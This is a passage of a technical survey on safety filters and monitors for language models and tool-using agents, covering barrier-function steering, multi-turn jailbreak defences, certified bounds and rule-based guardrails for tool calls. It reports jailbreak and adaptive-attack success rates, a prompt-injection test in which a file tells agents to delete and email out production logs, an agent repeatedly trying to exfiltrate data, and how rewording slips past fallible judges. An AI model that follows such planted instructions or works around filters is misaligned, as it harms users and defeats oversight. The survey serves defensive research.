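While the model writes, the program checks the activations at each token and leaves them unchanged if they are in the safe region. Otherwise it treats their change since the previous token as a velocity. It then finds the velocity u nearest to this one for which the rate of change of B is at least −αB, adds u to the previous activations and continues from the result.

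Suppose the activations were a single number h, with B = h and α = 0.01. If h moves from 0.5 to −0.1, the velocity is −0.6, but the condition requires it to be at least 0.001, so the program replaces −0.1 with 0.501. If the previous value was already −0.1, the corrected value is −0.099, which is still outside the safe region.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on four fairly small models. The table shows results with and without steering. The nine "familiar" attack methods also supplied training data, but with different harmful requests. No training data came from the adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat defended models.

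| Model | Familiar attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28% → 32% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20% → 21% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 42% → 43% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 28% → 29% |

Gemma shows how little a perfect score on familiar attacks can mean, since the adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time.

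Scores on a general-knowledge test changed by less than two percentage points. Qwen's score on school mathematics fell from 25 to 13 percent. It fell just as far with a tenth of the steering strength and with three other steering methods, so the drop may be due to the test set-up and not the barrier.

A larger α makes the corrections stronger. For Qwen, this stopped most adaptive attacks but made the model much less useful:

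| α | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 57% | 28% | 56% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 3% | 77% | 38% |

Random guessing on the general-knowledge test would score 25 percent.

According to the method's theorem, the correction keeps activations in the safe region if they are already there, and if they are outside, the violation shrinks by a factor of e^(−α) per step. The theorem assumes that the correction directly sets how the state moves. It also uses a condition for continuous motion, although activations jump from one token to the next. Tran and colleagues claim this only as a local approximation for one step.

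The approximation cannot simply be repeated from token to token. In a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the lower layers compute the next token's activations at layer 20 afresh from the text. A correction at layer 20 affects those activations only by changing which token the model picks. Proving invariance over a whole reply would therefore require a model of how tokens lead to activations, which the method lacks. The good test results are evidence that the corrections work, but the theorem does not explain why they should keep working for a thousand tokens.

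Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, prove a result for a whole trajectory. Their filter adjusts the first token's representation so that the last token's toxicity score stays a set distance below a threshold. But time in their idealised transformer represents depth in the network, so a guarantee "for all time" covers any number of layers rather than a conversation of any length. The guarantee also holds only while the trajectory stays in a region where the filter can influence the score, and it assumes corrections of unlimited size.

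In 150 trials of the filter on a toy transformer with two tokens, the score never crossed the threshold, but in 1.3 percent of trials it came closer than the guaranteed margin. This is probably because the computer updates the correction at intervals, whereas the proof assumes continuous updates.

### A barrier for whole conversations

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, work with turns instead of tokens. They acknowledge that the latest response is not a complete state, because the next response also depends on earlier turns. They therefore train a network to summarize the conversation as a list of 768 numbers, which it updates with the embedding of each new message. They train a second network to predict the embedding of the response from this summary and the message. The training data are recorded attacks on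 GPT-3.5.

A third network takes the summary and the user's new message as input before the language model answers. Its output h is the predicted probability of an unsafe response minus that of the most likely safe rating. The filter blocks the message if h + η ≥ 0, where η is a safety margin.

The barrier function is the highest value of h + η over all messages the user might reasonably send next. If it is negative, no such message should produce an unsafe response. The theorem requires it to be negative at each turn and to remain negative after any message the user might send, so the induction treats the user as an adversary.

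Nobody can search through every reasonable message, so Hu and colleagues assume that the messages in their recorded attacks are the worst possible ones. This gives them conditions they can train on. When the filter runs, it checks only the message it receives.

A program can refuse at any turn of a conversation, so checking one message at a time is less dangerous than checking one step at a time in a car, which may already be going too fast to stop. The hard part is recognising when to refuse, which depends entirely on the trained predictor.

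In tests of at most eight turns, the filter reduced the success rates of three kinds of attack on GPT-5 from 33–36 percent to 4–15 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates fell from 25–54 percent to 11–30 percent. The share of harmless requests refused rose from 5 to 12 percent for GPT-5 and from 4 to 7 percent for Claude.

The loss was much larger on exam questions asked without any earlier conversation. GPT-4o's score fell from 87 to 63 percent because the filter blocked many ordinary questions, and each of these counted as wrong. Without the margin η, the score was 85 percent, but one kind of attack still succeeded 65 percent of the time.

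*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) compares this barrier with a new defence, using seven kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B. The barrier lowered the average attack success rate from 75 to 51 percent. Two kinds of attack succeeded only 7.5 percent of the time, but another succeeded 87 percent of the time. A conversation cannot leave an invariant set, so the learned region is not invariant under the messages that real attackers send.

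### Certified safety over several turns

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) allows for some risk at each turn and bounds how fast it accumulates. Let p be the lowest probability, over all safe states and all permitted user messages, that the next turn is safe. By the same arithmetic as for the heater's relay, the probability of k safe turns in a row is then at least pᵏ. If p is 0.95, the guaranteed probability of ten safe turns in a row is only about 60 percent, and a 90 percent guarantee covers only two turns.

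They propose two ways to slow the decay. The first divides conversations into clusters with similar embeddings, on the assumption that staying in a cluster is safer than moving to another. In their example, a turn within a cluster is safe with probability 0.98 and a move between clusters with probability 0.7. If three of twenty turns are moves, the probability that all twenty are safe is at least 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or 24 percent, compared with 12 percent for a uniform 0.9 per turn. But the method needs a limit on the number of moves. If the user could change cluster at every turn, the bound would be 0.7²⁰, less than 0.1 percent.

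The second way uses *safety persistence*. From every safe state, there must be a probability of at least β that the next state is also safe and keeps at least a fixed fraction of the current state's distance from the unsafe region. The probability of k safe turns is then at least βᵏ. Liu and colleagues present this bound as an improvement on pᵏ when β is greater than p.

If both values are exact, β cannot be greater than p. Persistence includes being safe at the next turn, so if persistence has probability at least β from every safe state, then safety at the next turn does too, which means p is at least β. The bound can improve only if p has been underestimated. In the test on LLaMA-2, the estimates were 0.78 for p and 0.79 for β.

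Raising β to 0.98 would slow the decay, but the guarantee would still fall to 13 percent after a hundred turns. Only β = 1 gives a guarantee for all time, and the safe region is then an invariant set in the ordinary sense.

Liu and colleagues also prove that for some systems, the probability of staying safe for k turns is exactly pᵏ. In their example, each turn draws a new state at random, and that state is safe with probability p regardless of earlier turns. No analysis can give a better bound for such a system. A better bound for real conversations would need evidence that they behave differently from this example.

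They estimated their combined bound for six models, most of them old by late 2026. The table compares each estimate with the share of 100 test conversations that stayed safe under the stronger of two attacks.

| Model | Bound, 5 turns | Observed, 5 turns | Bound, 10 turns | Observed, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 28% | 46% | 8% | 30% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 36% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 62% | 18% | 45% |
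| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 65% | 22% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 78% | 32% | 62% |

The observed rates are 18 to 30 percentage points above the bounds. The bounds may be tighter than that gap suggests, because a cleverer attacker might have done better than the one in the test. The tests with more than five turns added harmless messages at the start, so the figures don't show whether the risk per turn falls as a conversation goes on.

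The "certified" guarantee is also limited, because it formally covers only a user who changes at most five characters of a reference message. The stronger attack changes the meaning of the conversation, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, although the bound held when the attack was tested. The probabilities are estimates from 100 samples per cluster. Even if all 100 were safe, the usual 95 percent confidence lower limit on the probability of staying safe would be only 97 percent per turn, which gives 74 percent over ten turns and 5 percent over a hundred.

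### Errors in the classifier

All four methods use a classifier or a score to define the safe set. A proof that the system stays in that set therefore does not rule out harmful text that the classifier or score accepts. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the learned barriers capturing the intended property, and that it applies to activations, not to the generated text.

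The errors can be large. Hu and colleagues tested their default predictor on three collections of harmful and harmless prompts, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a classifier that makes no mistakes. It scored 0.81, 0.75 and 0.57, matching or exceeding the existing filters they tested. The choice of classifier also affects the bound. When Liu and colleagues replaced their keyword-based detector with a neural one, the five-turn bound for the same LLaMA-2 model fell from 36 to 33 percent, while the observed safety rate rose from 55 to 59 percent.

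Singh and colleagues' filter needs a smooth classifier, so it may have to use a smooth copy of the real one, and they show how to allow for the error this introduces. If the two classifiers' scores never differ by more than 0.03 and the filter keeps a margin of 0.1 on the copy, the real classifier keeps a margin of at least 0.07. The same subtraction would work for the gap between the classifier's score and actual harm if anyone could bound that gap for every possible text. Nobody has such a bound, and there is no agreed numerical score for harm to compare with the classifier's.

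A classifier's average error rate is a poor substitute for a safety guarantee. The classifier is a fixed function, so a user who finds one text that it misses can often reuse that text. Safety against such a user depends on whether a missed text exists and how long it takes to find.

### Conversations without an end

The table shows what each guarantee assumes and how long it lasts.

| Source | State | How the state changes | User | Length covered |
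|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Activations at one layer | Assumed: the correction sets the movement | Not modelled | One token |
| Singh and colleagues | Token representations | Known equations of an idealised transformer | Not modelled | Depth of the network, within a certified region |
| Hu and colleagues | Learned summary of the dialogue | Learned from recorded attacks | Worst "reasonable" message | A fixed number of turns |
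| Liu and colleagues | Embedding of the dialogue | Estimated from samples | Worst change of up to five characters | Any number of turns, but the bound falls towards zero |

None of them gives a useful bound for an unlimited conversation. Liu and colleagues suggest using theirs to set a maximum conversation length, which limits the risk of one conversation. But the user can open another, as the faulty machine could start another repair job.

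Ordinary sampling is an obstacle because it gives every token a probability above zero, so every reply of a permitted length is possible. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it has a finite number of possible inputs, and the probability of any particular harmful reply has a minimum above zero. An unfiltered model that keeps answering forever will therefore eventually produce that reply, by the same argument as for the drone in Gaussian gusts, though the wait might be longer than the age of the universe. Many programs drop the least likely tokens before drawing one. The argument then no longer holds, but a guarantee would still require proving which replies remain possible.

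A filter on the text itself can give an exact guarantee for a narrower claim. If a program blocks every reply that contains a certain password, letter for letter, no reply the user sees will contain it, however long the conversation lasts and whatever the user writes. The proof needs no model of the user or the language model. But the language model could still spell the password backwards or give it in two halves. To rule those out, the safe set has to be defined by what a reader can work out from the replies, and then the program needs a classifier again.

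## Can an agent that uses tools be kept in a safe set?

A safe set is easier to define for an AI agent that acts through tools, such as commands that read files, send emails or make payments, than for a model that only writes replies. Software can check directly whether a program has deleted a file, while deciding whether a reply is harmful usually takes a classifier. The state can be a list of facts about files, permissions, money or machines. The language model is the policy, and nobody has to analyse it because a safety filter can check each tool call before it runs.

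### A filter built from logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) builds such a filter from an agent's ordinary logs. An engineer first chooses a few yes-or-no facts, called *predicates*. The paper's simulated file system has four: whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write files, whether it has confirmation for the task, and whether it has already made a destructive call. Each of the 16 combinations of these facts is a state, and two more states stand for "harm done" and "halted". The actions are types of tool call: read, change permissions, write, delete, send, and HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person.

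The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

1. The facts form a complete state. Given the facts and the call, the rest of the transcript says nothing more about what happens next.
2. An unsafe state is permanent.
3. HALT leads to a safe stop from every state that is not already unsafe.
4. The surroundings respond to a call in the same way whichever policy made it.

The engineer must also list every outcome that each call can have, but the probabilities come from the logs. The software counts how often each outcome followed each combination of state and call. It then considers all probabilities that are close enough to these frequencies. If there are R combinations and a call has k possible outcomes and n observations, the L1 error is at most

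√((2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)).

This holds for all combinations at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The engineer must fix n before looking at the logs, because how often an agent makes a call can depend on how earlier calls turned out. If the logs contain fewer than n observations, the software allows any probabilities for the listed outcomes.

Suppose R = 100, δ = 5 percent, and a call can be either harmless or harmful. After 10,000 calls, all harmless, the formula gives an error of 0.041. This error counts any probability shifted from harmless to harmful twice, once for each outcome, so the probability of harm may still be 2 percent.

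The software now computes the worst-case chance of harm. Let V₀ be 1 at unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. For k ≥ 1, Vₖ at a state is the highest average of Vₖ₋₁ at the next state, over all permitted calls and all probabilities that fit the logs. Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, every policy behind the filter has at most a V_T chance of causing harm within T calls. The policy may use the whole transcript, choose calls at random or select them to cause harm. An operator can therefore replace the language model without recomputing the bound.

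To choose the filter, the software starts by permitting everything, then forbids calls one at a time, each in a single state, until V_T at the start is below a chosen limit. It begins with calls that the task rarely needs and whose removal reduces the risk a lot. A filter that permits only HALT has zero risk, so the search always succeeds, though the filter it finds may be useless.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows that the simpler approach of setting a risk limit for each action separately can fail. In its example, two actions each pass such a test, but a policy that takes both exceeds the total limit. The paper also proves that no filter of the kind it studies is both safe and as permissive as possible.

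### No harm in 1,050 tasks

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 squares with a dangerous block in the middle, where the true probabilities are known. Moves slip 16 percent of the time, and a task lasts 16 steps. With 12,000 logged runs and a risk limit of 10 percent, the filter had a certified risk of 7.2 percent, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9 percent. They repeated the test with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk or the limit.

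In the file system, the logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent agent that never did anything dangerous. A filter that treated the observed frequencies as exact gave unseen hazards a probability of zero, so it certified zero risk and forbade nothing. With that filter in place, an adversarial policy caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter forbade 4.2 percent of the combinations of state and call, and the adversary caused no harm. A simpler rule, which forbade every combination with fewer than ten observations, was also safe but forbade 80.2 percent.

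They then put the same filter in front of seven policies: the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 language models, each run at two randomness settings. Each policy ran 150 tasks. In about a quarter of the tasks, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table shows five of the seven policies.

| Policy | Harm without filter | Harm with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
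|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more random | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

None of the 1,050 filtered tasks ended in harm. The filter also made the 3B model succeed more often. The model tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation, and when the filter blocked that call and prompted the model again, it asked for the confirmation.

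These models are far weaker than the best agents of late 2026, which might find gaps in the list of facts that a small model would miss. The sample is also weak evidence of safety over long use, so any confidence about that has to come from the proof. No harm occurred in 1,050 tasks, but the average risk could still be 0.29 percent per task, and at that rate the chance of harm within 1,000 tasks would be about 94 percent.

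### The cost of hidden history

The first assumption is the most doubtful, because a transcript may contain something relevant that the facts leave out. Let η be the largest L1 difference that this hidden history can make to the probabilities of the next state. Baheri and Wei prove that for a task of T calls, the bound rises by at most Tη/2, the same term as for an error in any world model. If η = 0.01, the increase is at most 5 percentage points for a task of ten calls and 100 points for a task of 200.

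They check the assumption by testing whether the next state depends on the previous state as well as the present one. With the full list of facts, none of the 15 combinations they could test in the file system showed such a dependence. When they removed the fact about confirmation, four of seven did. The test can therefore detect an incomplete list, though some incomplete lists may still pass.

The largest measured difference with the full list was 0.08. Random variation alone could easily produce a difference that large, so it is not evidence of hidden history. But if η really were 0.08, the allowance for ten calls would be 40 percentage points. These logs are much too small to confirm that η is negligible.

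If no sequence of permitted calls and listed outcomes leads to harm, hidden history doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, because it can change only how likely the harmless outcomes are.

### What happens as T grows

The bound V_T never falls as T increases and never exceeds 1, so it approaches a limit V. At every safe state where the agent is still running, V equals its highest possible average at the next state, so it does not rise on average under any permitted policy or any probabilities that fit the logs. V is also non-negative and equals 1 at unsafe states, so it is a supermartingale certificate, and by Ville's inequality it bounds the escape probability.

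V is also the smallest certificate that works for all these policies and probabilities. Any certificate W is at least V₀ everywhere. If W is at least Vₖ₋₁, then the highest average of W after one step is at least Vₖ, and W is at least that average. By induction, W is at least V_T for every T, and so at least V.

Removing the time limit does not increase δ, because δ is the chance that the true probabilities lie outside the range the software considers, and that chance does not depend on T.

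*Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (2022) proves that a similar calculation converges to the smallest solution of such an equation for another class of systems with uncertain probabilities. Larger solutions can be useless. For example, *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) points out that the constant 1 is always a solution when the probabilities are known.

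Stopping the calculation early may give too low a number, as with the faulty machine, so an engineer needs a certificate to guarantee a safe bound. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes certificates that bound the probabilities for all states at once.

The limit may be useless even when V_T is small. Take the call with 10,000 harmless outcomes in the logs, and suppose each harmless outcome returns the agent to the same state, where it may make the call again. The table gives the bound for this loop and for the same loop with a million in the logs.

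| Calls T | 10,000 observations | 1,000,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.6% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 87.2% | 18.4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 87.0% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

More logs only delay the rise, because a finite number of observations never reduces the possible risk to exactly zero. If the agent can repeat a loop for ever and harm on it cannot be ruled out from the logs, the bound tends to 1, and the true risk may too. On the grid, the adversary's 0.9 percent is for 16 steps. With unlimited time, it could presumably keep returning to the edge of the dangerous block until it slipped.

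The limit stays below 1 if the environment is likely enough to end the task. For example, if each step carries a risk of harm of at most 0.2 percent and ends the task safely with probability at least 10 percent, the chance of ever causing harm is at most 0.2/10.2, or about 2 percent. An agent that usually halts does not meet this condition by itself, because the bound also covers policies that never halt.

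The limit is zero if harm is impossible on every permitted path. An engineer might know, for instance, that a read-only account cannot delete anything. The permitted states then form an invariant set. In the file system, checking 16 calls ahead is enough to establish this, because the shortest path to harm visits each of the 16 combinations of facts at most once. Baheri and Wei report a bound of 0.00 for ten calls, which does not rule out harm on a later call.

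### Rules for tool calls

Engineers can also write the safe set as logical rules, without probabilities. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that transfers money. The state consists of the total paid out so far, the daily limit and the agent's privilege level. One rule keeps the total at or below the limit, which starts at 500. Another lets the limit differ from 500 only if the privilege level is at least 10.

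Before each call, a filter uses a satisfiability solver to check whether the resulting state would obey the rules. If an agent tries to move 600 in three payments of 200, the filter blocks the third. A blocked call leaves the state unchanged, so the same induction as for the heater applies, and the guarantee covers any number of calls and any policy the agent follows.

In their tests, the filter stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate transfer with any of the five language models that produced valid runs. A conventional access check, which looked at each transfer separately, was only 50 percent accurate with four of the five models. The accuracy of a language model acting as judge ranged from 43 to 100 percent. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision, while the judge took about 15 seconds. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations, not as a statistical benchmark.

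In a second test, an agent tried for twelve rounds to move confidential data from an internal network to the internet. It read the data, but the filter then marked the session, and a rule barred marked sessions from the internet. The agent eventually gave up.

The proof assumes that each call does exactly what its formal description states, and it covers only the rules someone has written. The published rules for transfers, for example, do not require amounts to be positive. If the payment tool accepted a transfer of −300, an agent could lower the recorded total and then spend more.

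A daily limit also has a time horizon, which is easy to overlook. The model never resets the total, so the agent can pay out at most 500 in total. If the model reset it each night, the rule would hold forever, yet up to 182,500 could leave the account every year.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a contract with one condition that must hold before the call and a second that the result must meet. The state is a record of verified information, and a result that fails the second condition is not added to it. This keeps the record consistent over any number of calls. But ToolGate checks the result after the tool has run, so rejecting the result of a payment does not reverse the payment. The record may then no longer match the world.

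Liu and colleagues measured task success but did not measure harm. On a benchmark of realistic tools, the contracts rejected 29.4 percent of calls, 17.6 percent before they ran and 11.8 percent after. GPT-5.2 completed 57.0 percent of tasks with the contracts and 37.6 percent without them.

### Predicting harm and steering away from it

A filter can also act on a predicted risk. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) also describes the state by yes-or-no facts, but it learns a single set of transition probabilities from the agent's own runs. At each step, its monitor computes the probability that the agent will never enter a state that experts have labelled unsafe. If this probability is below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

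They tested it on a simulated household robot that used GPT-4o-mini.

| Response to predicted risk | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

In simulated driving, a threshold of 30 percent triggered no alarms on safe runs and gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation. A threshold of 70 percent triggered an alarm on every safe run.

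The question "will the agent ever be unsafe?" has no time limit, but the answer is only an estimated probability. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario, while their formulas require at least 185 for a statistical guarantee in driving and at least 530 in the household. The estimates also apply only to the agent that was tested, so changing its language model requires new runs.

For the household robot, the method assigns a probability above zero to every transition that engineers consider possible, even if it never occurred in a run. So if a learned model never stops and always has some route to harm, the probability of staying safe forever is exactly zero. The monitor can distinguish safer situations from riskier ones only when tasks end.

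All these filters can respond to danger by refusing a call, which does not help a car about to hit an obstacle. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore train a filter that proposes a safe alternative. They define failure by outcomes, such as a collision or a shopping basket that exceeds the user's budget. The safe set contains every situation from which some policy could avoid failure forever. A small language model learns to estimate the smallest safety margin that the best such policy would have, using an encoding of recent text as the state.

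This is the controlled invariant set from control theory, but nobody has proved that the learned version is invariant. The training also discounts later margins, so a failure far in the future has little effect on the estimate. The training requires a fixed definition of failure and a simulator that reports outcomes.

In a driving task described entirely in text, the trained model reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs and failed in 18.8 percent. The failure rate was 13.2 percent for a version with access to the car's true position and 59.4 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The trained model overestimated its chances of recovery, flagging only 56 percent of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed.

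In a shopping task, the agent could remove at most five items before checkout and had to keep the basket under $50. The trained model succeeded from seven of eight starting baskets. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven, and the trained model's base model succeeded from five. Pandya and colleagues also used the filter to advise two simulated drivers. Safe arrivals rose from 45 to 64 percent for one driver, and from 26 to 42 percent for the other, who responded only to urgent warnings.

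| Source | State | Safe set | Guarantee | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baheri and Wei | Yes-or-no facts | No irreversible harm | Risk bound for every policy behind the filter | T calls, and longer if the limit is below 1 |
| Wu and colleagues | Totals, permissions and session marks | The written rules hold | Proof by induction | Any number of calls |
| Liu and colleagues | Record of verified information | The contracts hold | Only verified results enter the record | Any number of calls |
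| Wang, Poskitt and colleagues | Yes-or-no facts | No state labelled unsafe | None with the 30 runs used | No end time |
| Pandya and colleagues | Encoding of recent text | Failure is still avoidable | None | All time in the definition, discounted in training |

### When the facts are incomplete

The proofs above work when someone can list the relevant facts and the possible results of each call. In other settings, an agent may cause harm that no fact on the list records. For example, it might change a settings file, which the log records as an ordinary write, and a server might shut down after reading the file the next morning. Baheri and Wei's guarantee fails if the list of outcomes is incomplete, and Wu and colleagues explicitly assume no side effects outside the model.

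Harm can also build up over steps that are harmless on their own, as with the split payments. A running total solves that case, but only because someone foresaw it. In the main example in *ProbGuard*, a robot turns on the stove, leaves to fetch a parcel and stays away too long. The state has to include how long the robot has been out of the kitchen. HALT isn't safe here, because a robot that halts at the front door leaves the stove on. A filter would have to keep the robot close enough to get back in time, much as a terminal set keeps a car slow enough to brake.

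Filters are also poor at preventing omissions. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that a filter that blocks calls can prevent wrong actions but cannot make the agent take the right one. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". At the time of payment, a filter has no way to determine whether the confirmation will come. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with agents that would have confirmed, and if it allows the payment, it cannot reverse it when no confirmation follows.

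Other agents make the state larger still. If two agents share a bank account and each has its own filter with a limit of 500, both can obey their rules while 1,000 leaves the account. One filter with a shared total would prevent this, but only if every agent's payments go through it. Agents can also mislead each other. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which messages from other agents give an agent false beliefs, although no single message is openly malicious. The paper suggests an extra layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person.

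Some harms have no definition that software can check exactly. Ray compares a cap on payments with a rule against emailing personal information to people not on an approved list. A counter can enforce the cap, but only a fallible judge can decide whether an email contains personal information. Tests of the judge on recorded emails may not predict its performance in use, because a blocked agent can change what it tries next. If the judge misses 1 percent of violations, an agent that tries 100 rewordings of its email has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. For questions such as whether an investment suits a customer, people may not agree on what the judge should look for.

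### Narrow tasks and cautious filters

One approach is to certify agents only for narrow tasks. Bensalem and colleagues propose that an agent act only within a certified operating domain, defined by conditions such as the physical surroundings, the working sensors and who may give instructions. In their example, a care robot that visits residents' rooms skips any room closed for a medical procedure. If conditions leave the certified domain altogether, a person takes over or the robot moves to a minimal-risk state.

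The operator also sets how much autonomy the robot has, including the longest time it may act before a checkpoint. This limit reintroduces a time horizon, but its purpose is to keep the robot's information about its surroundings from getting too out of date. Each period must still end in a safe stop, and any risk per period accumulates across periods.

Wu and colleagues accept a similar restriction. They consider their method better suited to protecting a short list of non-negotiable rights than to enforcing broad commercial rules.

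Another option is to treat whatever is unknown as dangerous. Baheri and Wei's filter blocks unseen calls if their listed outcomes include harm. In the file system, this hardly hindered the competent agent, because it never needed the blocked calls. Such caution can hinder an agent far more when danger is hard to tell from ordinary work. The strictest monitor in *ProbGuard* nearly eliminated unsafe behaviour, but the robot then completed only about one task in ten.

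Engineers can also use irreversibility as a stand-in for harm. Even if they disagree about which outcomes are bad, they can list the tool calls that nobody can undo, such as permanent deletions and completed payments, and require a person's approval for each. This covers many of the worst accidents without a theory of harm. It misses damage that is serious but reversible, such as taking a hospital's records offline for a day. It also requires approval for far too many actions, because nobody can unsend even an ordinary email. Someone then has to decide which emails need approval, which again requires a judgement about harm.
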